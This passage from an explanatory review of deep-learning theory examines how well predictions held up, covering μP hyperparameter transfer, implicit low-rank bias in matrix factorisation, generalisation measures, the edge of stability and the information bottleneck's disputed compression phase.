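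Lingle also tried more than a dozen changes to the setup, with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Transfer still worked with most of them, but it failed with trainable scaling factors in the normalisation layers and with the usual form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It also failed with the usual scaling of attention scores (the numbers that control how much each token draws on the others). This last failure was unexpected because the usual scaling differed from μP's only by a constant factor in these models, which should not matter according to the theory. Transfer worked again when Lingle used more precise arithmetic and averaged three runs, so rounding errors and chance probably caused the failure.

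Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) tuned a model with 150 million parameters. Its best learning rate was still best at 380 and 600 million parameters, but at 1.43 billion the best rate was about a third as high. The matching rates were the highest ones tried, so even the matches are weak evidence. In a harder test, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned image classifiers on one data set and transferred the settings to another. This worked well for three models but poorly for a fourth with many more layers, a failure that may be due more to depth than to width. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree over whether settings transfer across depth at all.

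Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, are another difficult case. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports a version of μP that transfers learning rates across width in these models. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), however, describes reliable transfer as an open problem for models with more than about 128 small experts.

The largest challenge comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They used the standard parametrisation and fitted a formula for the best learning rate to mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters:

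learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Under the fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters lowers the learning rate by 14 per cent, and doubling the number of training tokens lowers it by 22 per cent. On models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens, the formula gave better test scores than μTransfer from a model with 2 billion parameters. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU with the formula's rate and 42.2 per cent with μTransfer.

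In this case, a curve with no theoretical basis did better than μP. But the comparison used only one learning rate per method on each large model, so it can't show whether the best rate under μP had moved or whether μP would have done worse even at its best rate. The transfer also had to allow for a longer training run, which the original theory doesn't cover.

Zhou and colleagues also checked one of the theory's reasons for avoiding the standard parametrisation: it predicts that attention scores will grow out of control as networks get wider. The scores in their models did not grow this way. Many recent models normalise the quantities that go into these scores, and when Zhou and colleagues left this step out of the calculation, the growth appeared. The theory had been right about older designs, but engineers had since fixed the problem in another way.

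### Other routes to the same result

Yang and colleagues argued that μP should be the only parametrisation that allows hyperparameters to transfer across width. Everett and colleagues tested this by training tens of thousands of models with four parametrisations and three optimisers, at 14 widths and up to 26.8 billion parameters. Hyperparameters could transfer under all four parametrisations if each type of layer had its own learning rate. The best results with Adam came from the standard parametrisation with a constant learning rate for the embedding layer and rates inversely proportional to width for the others. This setup uses μP's learning rates but not its special treatment of the output layer's initial weights.

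According to the theory, the standard parametrisation can't learn features in the infinite-width limit, whatever its learning rates. That conclusion assumes that changes in the features line up fully with the output layer's initial weights. When Everett and colleagues dropped the assumption, the conclusion no longer followed. Researchers have since found transfer in another case that the theory doesn't cover. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) describes an optimiser whose best learning rate stayed nearly the same across widths, even though the optimiser breaks the conditions usually required for μP.

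Kalra and Barkeshli tried to find out which part of μP makes hyperparameters transfer. In their setup, μP differed from the standard parametrisation in four ways: the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalisation layers' learning rate, the output layer's initial weights and the scaling of attention scores. They tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard parametrisation transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the standard parametrisation's instability. They had not expected that a layer learning too slowly would make training unstable.

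This partly supports the theory, since the constant embedding rate is one of μP's rules and the one with the simplest derivation. But it also suggests that most of the other changes are unnecessary. The experiments were limited to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, one data set and a single run for each configuration. Their findings also conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who tuned separate learning rates for the embeddings and three other parts of their models and gained almost nothing over a single well-chosen rate.

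### A correct prediction with the wrong reason

The derivation of μP assumes that updates stay aligned with a layer's inputs, so that their effects add up across the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this during the training of LLaMA models. They expressed the effect of an update as

relative change in outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

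The alignment ratio compares how well the update and the existing weights line up with the inputs. In the theory, it grows as the square root of the layer's width, so a layer 16 times wider has a ratio 4 times larger. μP compensates by making the relative change in the wider layer's weights 4 times smaller. In the experiments, the ratio depended on width this way only at the very start of training, and soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, μP's correction would make features in the wider network change 4 times too slowly.

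The assumption fails partly because each update uses so much text. An update combines contributions from every token in the batch. For any given token, each of the other contributions has only a small effect, but there are a great many of them. The theory takes the width to infinity while the batch size stays fixed, so the width becomes far larger than the batch. Kosson and colleagues' networks were close to the opposite extreme, with batches of about a million tokens and layers with at most about 6,000 inputs.

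The learning rate transferred anyway, and they attribute this to weight decay. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Updates make the weights grow and decay makes them shrink, until the two balance. From then on, the relative change in the weights is proportional to √(ηλ). If μP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, the relative change stays 4 times smaller in the wide network. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 16, a practice called *independent* weight decay, ηλ stays the same and so does the relative change.

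Kosson and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with both kinds of weight decay. The learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the usual kind, as several other groups had also found. So transfer worked when, for most of training, weight decay cancelled the correction that the theory prescribes. Early in training, the correction still kept updates small, much like a warmup. To test this, they removed μP's scaling of the learning rate and added a stronger warmup that rose exponentially. The learning rate then transferred nearly as well, though the method needed some tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work.

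Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Lingle and Everett and colleagues both found good transfer without it. Kosson and colleagues reply that, without decay, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, which also evens out the relative changes. Kalra and Barkeshli found that weight decay made the loss more predictable but could not fix an unstable parametrisation, and that stable ones transferred without it. The alignment measurements are strong evidence that the theory's stated reason fails for most of a long training run, but it is less certain which explanation should replace it.

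Simon and colleagues count hyperparameter transfer among the practical gains from deep learning theory. The prediction was risky, because the best learning rate changes a lot with width in the standard parametrisation. But its success is not evidence for the original explanation over the one based on weight decay, since both imply that the best rate will stay the same. To tell them apart, researchers had to measure a quantity inside the network that the derivation relied on. The difference matters in practice, because an engineer who believed the original explanation would keep the relative changes smaller in wide networks throughout training, as the usual form of weight decay does, and the learning rate would then transfer poorly.

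## Which solution gradient descent chooses

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways, and some of these solutions do badly on new data. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that generalise, even when nothing in the loss favours them. Researchers call this tendency *implicit bias* or *implicit regularisation*. Explicit penalties can also favour some solutions, as when weight decay favours circuits that do the same job with smaller weights, but networks often generalise without such penalties.

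For linear models, the bias is easy to work out. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its only training example requires x + 2y = 5, so every point on that line fits. The gradient of the squared error always lies along the direction (1, 2), so a run that starts at (0, 0) moves along that direction and stops at (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin. By the same reasoning, gradient descent on a linear regression with any number of weights, starting from zero, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Many theorists hoped that training deeper networks would also minimise some measure of size, or *norm*, and that the only task left was to identify it.

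### The nuclear norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, proposed a norm for a very simple two-layer network. Its task is to complete a table of numbers, or matrix, from a few known entries, such as the ratings some viewers have given some films. Gradient descent on the table itself can't do this, because the unknown entries don't affect the loss and so never change. Gunasekar and colleagues instead wrote the table as a product of two matrices and ran gradient descent on those factors. Each entry of the product depends on a row of one factor and a column of the other, so fitting the known entries also changes the unknown ones.

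They conjectured that, with very small steps and starting values close to zero, gradient descent finds the table with the smallest *nuclear norm* that fits. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate patterns that make it up. The matrix's *rank* is the number of singular values above zero. For example, a two-by-two table might have rows (4, 2) and (2, w), where w is unknown.

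| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.83 and 0.83 | 5.66 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 and 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.56 and 1.44 | 7 | 2 |

The nuclear norm reaches its minimum of 5 when w = 1, so the conjecture implies that gradient descent will fill in 1. The second row is then half the first, a pattern that someone completing the table by eye might look for.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for a special case in which the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them makes no difference. They also searched three-by-three problems exhaustively, using 15 arrangements of four known entries and ten possible values for each entry. With small starting values, most solutions had a nuclear norm close to the minimum.

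On a real collection of about 100,000 film ratings, gradient descent on the factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876. This was far below the 20,912 from gradient descent on the table itself, but still 6 per cent above the minimum of 8,391. Some of the simulations had similar gaps. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the starting values might not have been small enough, that numerical errors might be responsible, or that the conjecture might need weakening. In hindsight, the test errors on the ratings also hinted at a problem with the conjecture. Gradient descent had a lower test error than the solution with the minimum nuclear norm (0.263 against 0.288), so whatever it was minimising seemed to suit the data better.

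### A preference for low rank

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora, Hu and colleagues looked for cases in which the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is not the one with the lowest rank. They used 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and varied the number of known entries. When many entries are known, the two solutions are the same, so an experiment can't show whether gradient descent tends towards low nuclear norm or low rank. When few entries were known, the solutions differed, and gradient descent found solutions with a lower *effective rank* but a higher nuclear norm than the minimum. Effective rank is a version of rank that gives little weight to small singular values. The gaps in the 2017 experiments had also appeared when there were few measurements.

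This preference was stronger when Arora and colleagues used three factors instead of two. The existing theory gave no reason to expect that, since they had shown that the 2017 proof for the special case works for any number of factors. They therefore derived how quickly each singular value σ grows during training. With N factors, its speed is proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/N)

multiplied by how strongly the loss pulls on it. Suppose the loss pulls equally on two singular values, 1 and 0.1. Without factorisation (N = 1), they grow at the same speed. With two factors the larger one grows 10 times as fast, and with three factors about 22 times as fast. A few large singular values can therefore fit the data before the others have moved far from zero.

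Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, went further and proved that sometimes no norm can explain which solution gradient descent chooses. Their example is a table with rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), where w is again unknown. Its nuclear norm is √(w² + 4), which is smallest when w is 0, and minimizing any other norm also keeps w within limits. Its rank is always 2, but a large w brings it very close to rank 1. At w = 100, the singular values are 100.01 and 0.01. A preference for small norms therefore predicts a moderate w, while a preference for low rank predicts that w will keep growing.

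The proof uses the determinant, which is the product of the unknown top-left entry, w, and the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries. Razin and Cohen showed that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the determinant's sign. With random starting values, the determinant has an even chance of starting positive. If it does, w times the bottom-right entry always exceeds the product of the other two. Training pushes those two towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0. When the bottom-right entry reaches 0.01, w must be about 100 or more, and it grows without limit as the fit improves. In experiments with ordinary small steps, w did grow as the loss fell.

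Razin and Cohen acknowledged that this doesn't strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, which applies only when training settles on a definite table. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, gave an explicit counterexample to the conjecture. They think gradient descent instead follows a process they call *greedy low-rank learning*. It first looks for the best table of rank 1, moves on to rank 2 only if it can't fit the data with rank 1, and so on. They showed that gradient descent is equivalent to this process for two factors, given vanishingly small starting values and some further assumptions.

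The stages are easiest to see when every entry is known. If the true table has a singular value μ and training starts from a small value α, the network learns that singular value at a time of about

ln(1/α) / (2μ)

When α is one millionth, a singular value of 4 appears at about time 1.7 and a singular value of 1 at about time 6.9. Between those times, the learned table has almost exactly rank 1.

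The nuclear norm conjecture was a good prediction to test because it was exact, Gunasekar and colleagues published it before anyone ran the decisive experiments, and other researchers could show that it was wrong. Most of the early evidence in its favour also fitted the low-rank account, so its successes in simulations were weaker evidence than they seemed. The low-rank account began as an explanation of known results, but Razin and Cohen then tried it on *tensors*, tables with more than two dimensions. Factorising a tensor corresponds to training a certain kind of nonlinear network, and gradient descent again tended to find solutions of low rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) still presents the idea cautiously, as a "potentially more useful interpretation" than norms. Neither account predicts which of two ordinary image classifiers will do better on new photographs.

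### Measures that should predict generalisation

Researchers have tried to answer that question with quantities calculated from a trained network and its training data. They use these quantities to try to predict the *generalisation gap*, the test error rate minus the training error rate. One candidate is *flatness*, or how far the weights can move before the training loss rises much. A solution in a flat region may be less finely tuned to the training examples. Another is the *margin*, the amount by which a network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. Others are norms of the weights.

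Many of these measures come from theorems that put an upper limit on a network's test error. For real networks the limits are usually too loose to be informative, but a measure might still rank networks correctly by test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three possible values each. They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, because differences in loss would have helped predict which ones generalised.

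They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks perfectly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. If there are no ties, the share of network pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (the opposite of flatness), relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |
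| Path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network | 0.373 | 69% |
| Margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | 37% |
| A bound based on each layer's largest singular value | −0.537 | 23% |

Although the last of these is a bound from a theorem, its predictions were far worse than guessing. Networks that should have generalised better according to the bound usually generalised worse.

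A decent τ can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which ranked networks perfectly by depth and guessed among networks of equal depth would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth measure's score fell to 0.11 on this test, while sharpness scored 0.516. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true generalisation gap, with random errors of about 2 percentage points added, scored 0.487.

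That is an impressive result for sharpness, but it was the best of more than 40 candidates. Jiang and colleagues had first tried a complete bound containing this quantity, which did not improve on earlier versions, and then noticed that the quantity did better alone. Selecting a measure this way tends to make it look better than it is, although repeated runs and a second data set gave consistent results.

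Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued against averaging results at all, because a theory of generalisation should work throughout the range of conditions it covers, and a good average can hide conditions in which it always fails. They tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons. Each test took two training setups that differed in one respect, such as depth, and trained ten networks with each, which gave 100 pairs. Every measure had at least one test in which it ranked every pair the wrong way round.

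Changes in depth caused many of the failures. One measure based on flatness did well when the depth increased from three to four, but failed completely from four to five. Changes in width were hard to test because they usually made little difference to generalisation. Of 4,000 such comparisons, only 328 showed a difference larger than the noise.

This standard is severe, because a measure that is right in 95 per cent of setups fails it, as does one that is right in half. Ten random starts may also provide little more evidence than one if a measure nearly always ranks the same setup first. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and on one of their two data sets they found measures that performed well in 90 per cent of the setups. But someone with a new network does not know the conditions in which a measure fails, and cannot learn them from an average score.

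### A competition with hidden networks

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest that several of these researchers organised at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, meant to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The networks were divided into eight groups, called tasks. Entrants could download two tasks and see their scores on two more. The organisers kept the other four hidden and used only those to choose the winners.

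The contest opened on 14 July, began its final phase on 22 October, and closed to entries on 1 November, according to CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020). It used 550 networks trained on six collections of images, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024). The scoring rule measured how much a program's ranking of the networks revealed about their true ranking beyond what the hyperparameters revealed, so a program could not win just by detecting a network's depth.

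This design gives much better evidence than the earlier studies that the predictions preceded the results, because entrants had to commit to a program and could not adjust it to networks they had never seen. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), a report by one of the teams, notes that the team learned its final score on the hidden tasks only after the contest ended. The measure that predicted best changed from task to task, the same weakness that Dziugaite and colleagues had found.

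The winning team used several methods that examine how a network encodes its training images in its inner layers, according to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023). *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) tested a simpler method. It used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new images resembling its training images, to make an artificial test set, and then measured each classifier's accuracy on that set. This method beat all of the top three teams by a large margin on tasks that involved CIFAR-10 or one common network design. The competition had ended by then, so the tasks were no longer hidden, but the researchers say they did no tuning for this result.

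An artificial test set is useful when real test data have run out, but it explains very little. Dziugaite and colleagues had made the same point about ordinary test data, which give a precise estimate of a network's error without showing what causes it. The competition's organisers wanted better theories as well as better predictions, but the artificial test set improved predictions without adding much to theory. The search for a reliable theoretical measure has had little success so far, and *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are still fragile.

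### The edge of stability

Curvature also plays a part in the theory of training, where it led to a much more precise prediction. Imagine a loss with a single weight x, shaped like a bowl with the formula ½Sx². S is the curvature, and a larger S means steeper sides. The gradient is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − ηS)x

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5. The weight jumps to the other side of the bowl at every step but lands closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, so each jump lands further from the bottom, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times its original size. The boundary between convergence and divergence is at S = 2/η, which is 200 here.

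The *sharpness* of a network is the curvature of its loss in the direction where it curves most (a narrower definition than the one Jiang and colleagues used). The classical advice was to choose a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. The theory gave strong reason to expect training to break down above that value.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), using gradient descent with each step calculated from the whole training set. The sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, and the weights began to oscillate as the theory predicted. But the sharpness then stayed near 2/η, so the run did not move permanently to a flatter region. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run, so training did not diverge or stall.

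Cohen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate partway through training, which raises the boundary. For example, a cut from 0.01 to 0.005 moves it from 200 to 400. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new boundary. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness, because the sharpness would not have risen after the cut if the network had already been as sharp as it could get.

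Classical theory therefore gave the correct threshold, 2/η, but predicted the wrong outcome, because it assumes that the curvature stays the same as the weights move. In a real network, the curvature changes. Nobody seems to have predicted that training would settle at the threshold before researchers observed it, but anyone can now use the finding to predict the sharpness of a new network trained the same way. Simon and colleagues list both the edge of stability and scaling laws as simple empirical laws. The edge of stability has the advantage that its value, 2/η, requires no fitting, whereas researchers have to fit the constants of a scaling law to each new training recipe.

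The next step was to explain why the sharpness stops there. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves in the same way, and proved that it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Stopping so close to 2/η needed explaining because, in simpler problems such as matrix factorisation, training can also go through a high sharpness without diverging, but it often ends much further below that value.

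The edge of stability is a kind of implicit bias, because a higher learning rate leads to a flatter solution. It also suggests a reason to be cautious about the success of flatness in the generalisation tests: if the learning rate affects both flatness and generalisation, the two can be correlated without either causing the other. Jiang and colleagues had warned that any hyperparameter could create this kind of misleading correlation.

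### Predicting the averaged path

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and a partly different team described the observation mathematically. Following every oscillation would be impractical, so they derived a smooth curve, the *central flow*, that follows the average position of the weights.

A valley that gradually narrows shows how it works. The floor slopes down towards the narrow end, so gradient descent moves that way and the sharpness S rises. Once S passes 2/η, the weights start to bounce between the walls. At a distance x from the middle, the wall is ½Sx² high, so it is lower where the valley is wider and S is smaller. Downhill on the wall therefore points partly back towards the wide end. The bouncing grows until this backward push cancels the forward one, and the sharpness stops rising. The weights can still move in any other direction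 that lowers the loss.

When there is one unstable direction, averaging over the bounces gives

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

Here w is the average position of the weights and t counts training steps. The first term is ordinary gradient descent on the loss L. The second pushes towards lower sharpness S, with a strength that depends on σ², the average squared size of the bounces. Nobody has to measure σ² in a real run. While the network is at the edge, the sharpness stays constant, and only one value of σ² makes that happen:

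σ² = −2 (∇L · ∇S) / ‖∇S‖²

This is positive whenever following the loss alone would increase the sharpness. The equations thus predict both the path of the weights and the size of the oscillations around it, so an error could show up in either prediction.

The central flows accurately predicted the long-run paths of real networks in the team's experiments. The match was generally better with squared-error loss than with *cross-entropy*, the loss used for language models and most classifiers. It also got worse as the learning rate increased. The equations may fail for networks whose components change slope abruptly, including the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

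These limits exclude much of what developers do. Calculating a central flow also takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks on small data sets, so developers can't use it as a quick forecast of a large training run. It is useful for testing an explanation, because the theory has no fitted constants and has to predict the whole path from the starting weights. If its account of the oscillations were wrong, the predicted path would move further and further from the real one. The same researchers derived and tested the equations, so the usual caution about unreported failures applies. The equations predict only where training goes, not whether the resulting network will do well on new data, which the generalisation measures were supposed to predict.

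## The information bottleneck's compression phase

Norms, margins and flatness describe a network's weights or its final scores. Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, looked for the cause of generalisation in the layers between input and output. In his theory, a trained network does well on new data because its layers have discarded details of the input that are irrelevant to the answer, such as the colour of the carpet when the task is to tell dogs from cats. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), AI researchers widely shared a video of a talk in which Tishby presented evidence for the theory. The theory offered a general law of training, and other groups soon tested it on new networks.

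### Measuring what a layer keeps

The theory relies on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and the resulting activity T of a layer, it is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))]

The sum runs over all pairs of an input x and an activity pattern t, and p stands for probability. If X and T are unrelated, p(x,t) equals p(x)p(t), so every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. Identifying one of 4,096 equally likely inputs takes 12 yes-or-no questions. If every input produces a different pattern in the layer, the pattern is enough to identify the input, and the mutual information is 12 bits. If there are only two patterns and each comes from half the inputs, the mutual information is 1 bit.

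In 1999, Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek defined an ideal compromise between keeping and discarding information. If Y is the correct label, the ideal representation minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

In the information bottleneck method, the ideal representation keeps little information about the input but as much as possible about the label, and a parameter, β, sets the balance between the two aims. In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a well-trained network should approach this ideal.

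### Fitting, then compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked both quantities throughout training. Their networks had to label each of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits yes or no, and the layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit used the *tanh* function, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1 and *saturates*, or flattens out, at both ends. To calculate the information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

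Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed two phases of training. For the first few hundred *epochs* (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of epochs after that, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase *compression* and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

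They attributed compression to the random choice of training examples at each step. After about 350 epochs, the gradient's variation from batch to batch was larger than its average size, so the weights moved mostly at random. They argued that this random movement leads to layers that keep as little information about the input as the training error allows.

The compression phase surprised Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who explained it only after seeing it. They predicted that other networks would behave the same way, but had checked only a few other labelling rules, all on small artificial problems. They wrote that they were "convinced that our analysis and observations are general" and expected even sharper transitions in larger networks, though they also said the finding needed checking on larger problems. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they measured only the gradients,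 which showed the same change from steady to noisy. They argued that this change was enough for compression to occur.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's evidence that compression helps generalisation was mixed from the start. When they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the network overfitted, and they attributed this largely to the compression phase, during which the layers lost information about the label.

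### Tests on other networks

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit and was already the usual choice in practice. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, even when information was estimated without bins.

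Next, they studied linear networks, whose units add up their weighted inputs. With normally distributed inputs and an assumed amount of noise in the hidden layer, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. They found no compression in either a network that generalised well or one that overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the patterns compressed but still overfitted. Compression therefore seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

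To test whether randomness in the training steps causes compression, they calculated each step from the whole training set, which removes that randomness. Tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and ReLU networks still did not compress. The change from steady to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that never compressed, including some trained on MNIST. This undermined the argument that noisy gradients are enough to show that a network is compressing.

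Saxe and colleagues found a limited form of forgetting. They gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 that were noise. The network's information about the noise inputs eventually fell, although its information about the input as a whole did not. This happened while the network was still fitting the data, so there was no separate compression phase.

### How binning produces apparent compression

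Saxe and colleagues used a model with a single hidden unit to trace the apparent compression to the bins. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the input is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the unit multiplies it by a weight w before applying tanh. For any positive w, the eight outputs are distinct, so the output identifies the input and the true mutual information between them is 3 bits.

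The table shows the information measured with 30 bins between −1 and 1, except in the last column, which is for ReLU instead of tanh and uses 100 bins from zero to the largest output, 12.

| Weight w | Tanh outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.83 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
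| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.8 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 0.995, then three values above 0.9999 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

When the weight is tiny, all four positive inputs give outputs in the first bin above zero, and the negative inputs give outputs in the first bin below it. The measurement therefore distinguishes only positive from negative inputs, which is 1 bit. As the weight grows, the outputs spread into separate bins and the measured information rises to 3 bits. When the weight grows further, the unit saturates. The outputs for all the positive inputs gradually move into the top bin, which covers everything from 0.933 to 1, and the measured information falls back to 1 bit.

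If the weight grows during training, the measured information rises and then falls for a long time, although the unit has lost no information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that the weights in their networks grew considerably. With ReLU, the four negative inputs all give zero, which does lose information, but the positive outputs keep spreading apart and the measured information never falls.

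Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and were struck by how similar the networks' paths were. Repetition made a chance result less likely, but all 50 measurements used the same bins, so it could not reveal an error that the bins caused. The jumps in ability that appear when researchers give credit only for complete answers also come from a measure too coarse to register gradual change. In the 50 networks, the measure also produced the pattern that the theory required, so the error looked like support for the theory. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could have found the problem by making the bins much smaller, or by trying the measurement on a network whose true mutual information they already knew.

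### The dispute over estimators

The dispute began while Saxe's paper was under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply, "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", in which they accused Saxe's team of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression phase in ReLU networks.

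Other researchers found evidence for the defence. Morteza Noshad and colleagues built a new estimator and observed both phases in the disputed ReLU example. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also blamed the earlier estimation methods. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists further reports of compression with ReLU, including a study of MNIST in which it appeared only with weight decay. Of the studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv and another colleague wrote one of the six that did not.

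The defenders were right that a poor estimator can hide compression. But the theory had not specified which estimator to use, so they could blame the estimator for any failure. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) also qualified their claim in an updated version of their paper, which says that ReLU networks do not compress "under standard training procedures".

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the matter with networks whose units could take only 256 values during both training and analysis. This let them calculate the information without binning the values afterwards. On the original task, they found compression in the output layer and in the last hidden layer of tanh networks, but in no hidden layer of ReLU networks. A ReLU network that passed MNIST digits through a two-unit layer did compress slightly. They also repeated the earlier analysis of ReLU networks with 30 bins instead of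 100 and got an impossible result, in which some later layers had more information about the label than earlier layers.

### Compression as clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained that the true mutual information between the input and a layer can't change during training in a tanh network without noise, so the binned measurements had been tracking something else. The true value is infinite if the inputs are continuous, and for the 4,096 patterns it stays at 12 bits for almost any choice of weights. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves approached this constant value and the compression disappeared.

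So that the mutual information could change, they added a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training. A small enough amount had almost no effect on accuracy. With noise, two inputs are hard to tell apart if their activity patterns are close together, so the mutual information depends on how far apart the patterns are. In the original tanh network, the patterns first spread out and then gathered into tight clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, so the information rose and then fell. Binning has a similar effect, because tightly clustered patterns occupy fewer bins.

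So the 2017 measurements had detected a real change in the network, but the change was in the geometry of the patterns. Goldfeld and colleagues also corrected Saxe's account. Saturation is one way to form clusters, but they found that a linear network and a small network with *leaky ReLU*, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, could form them too. Both networks showed compression once noise was present.

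The claim that compression improves generalisation still did not hold when compression was understood as clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second tanh network with a penalty that kept its units from saturating. This almost eliminated compression, but test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the first network, which did compress. In the first network, the test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two of its layers were still compressing. The difference in accuracy is small, but the theory predicted that the network without compression would do worse.

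### Work from 2025 and 2026

The clustering account has held up best. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved a limit on the information that a layer keeps about the input beyond what it keeps about the label:

I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

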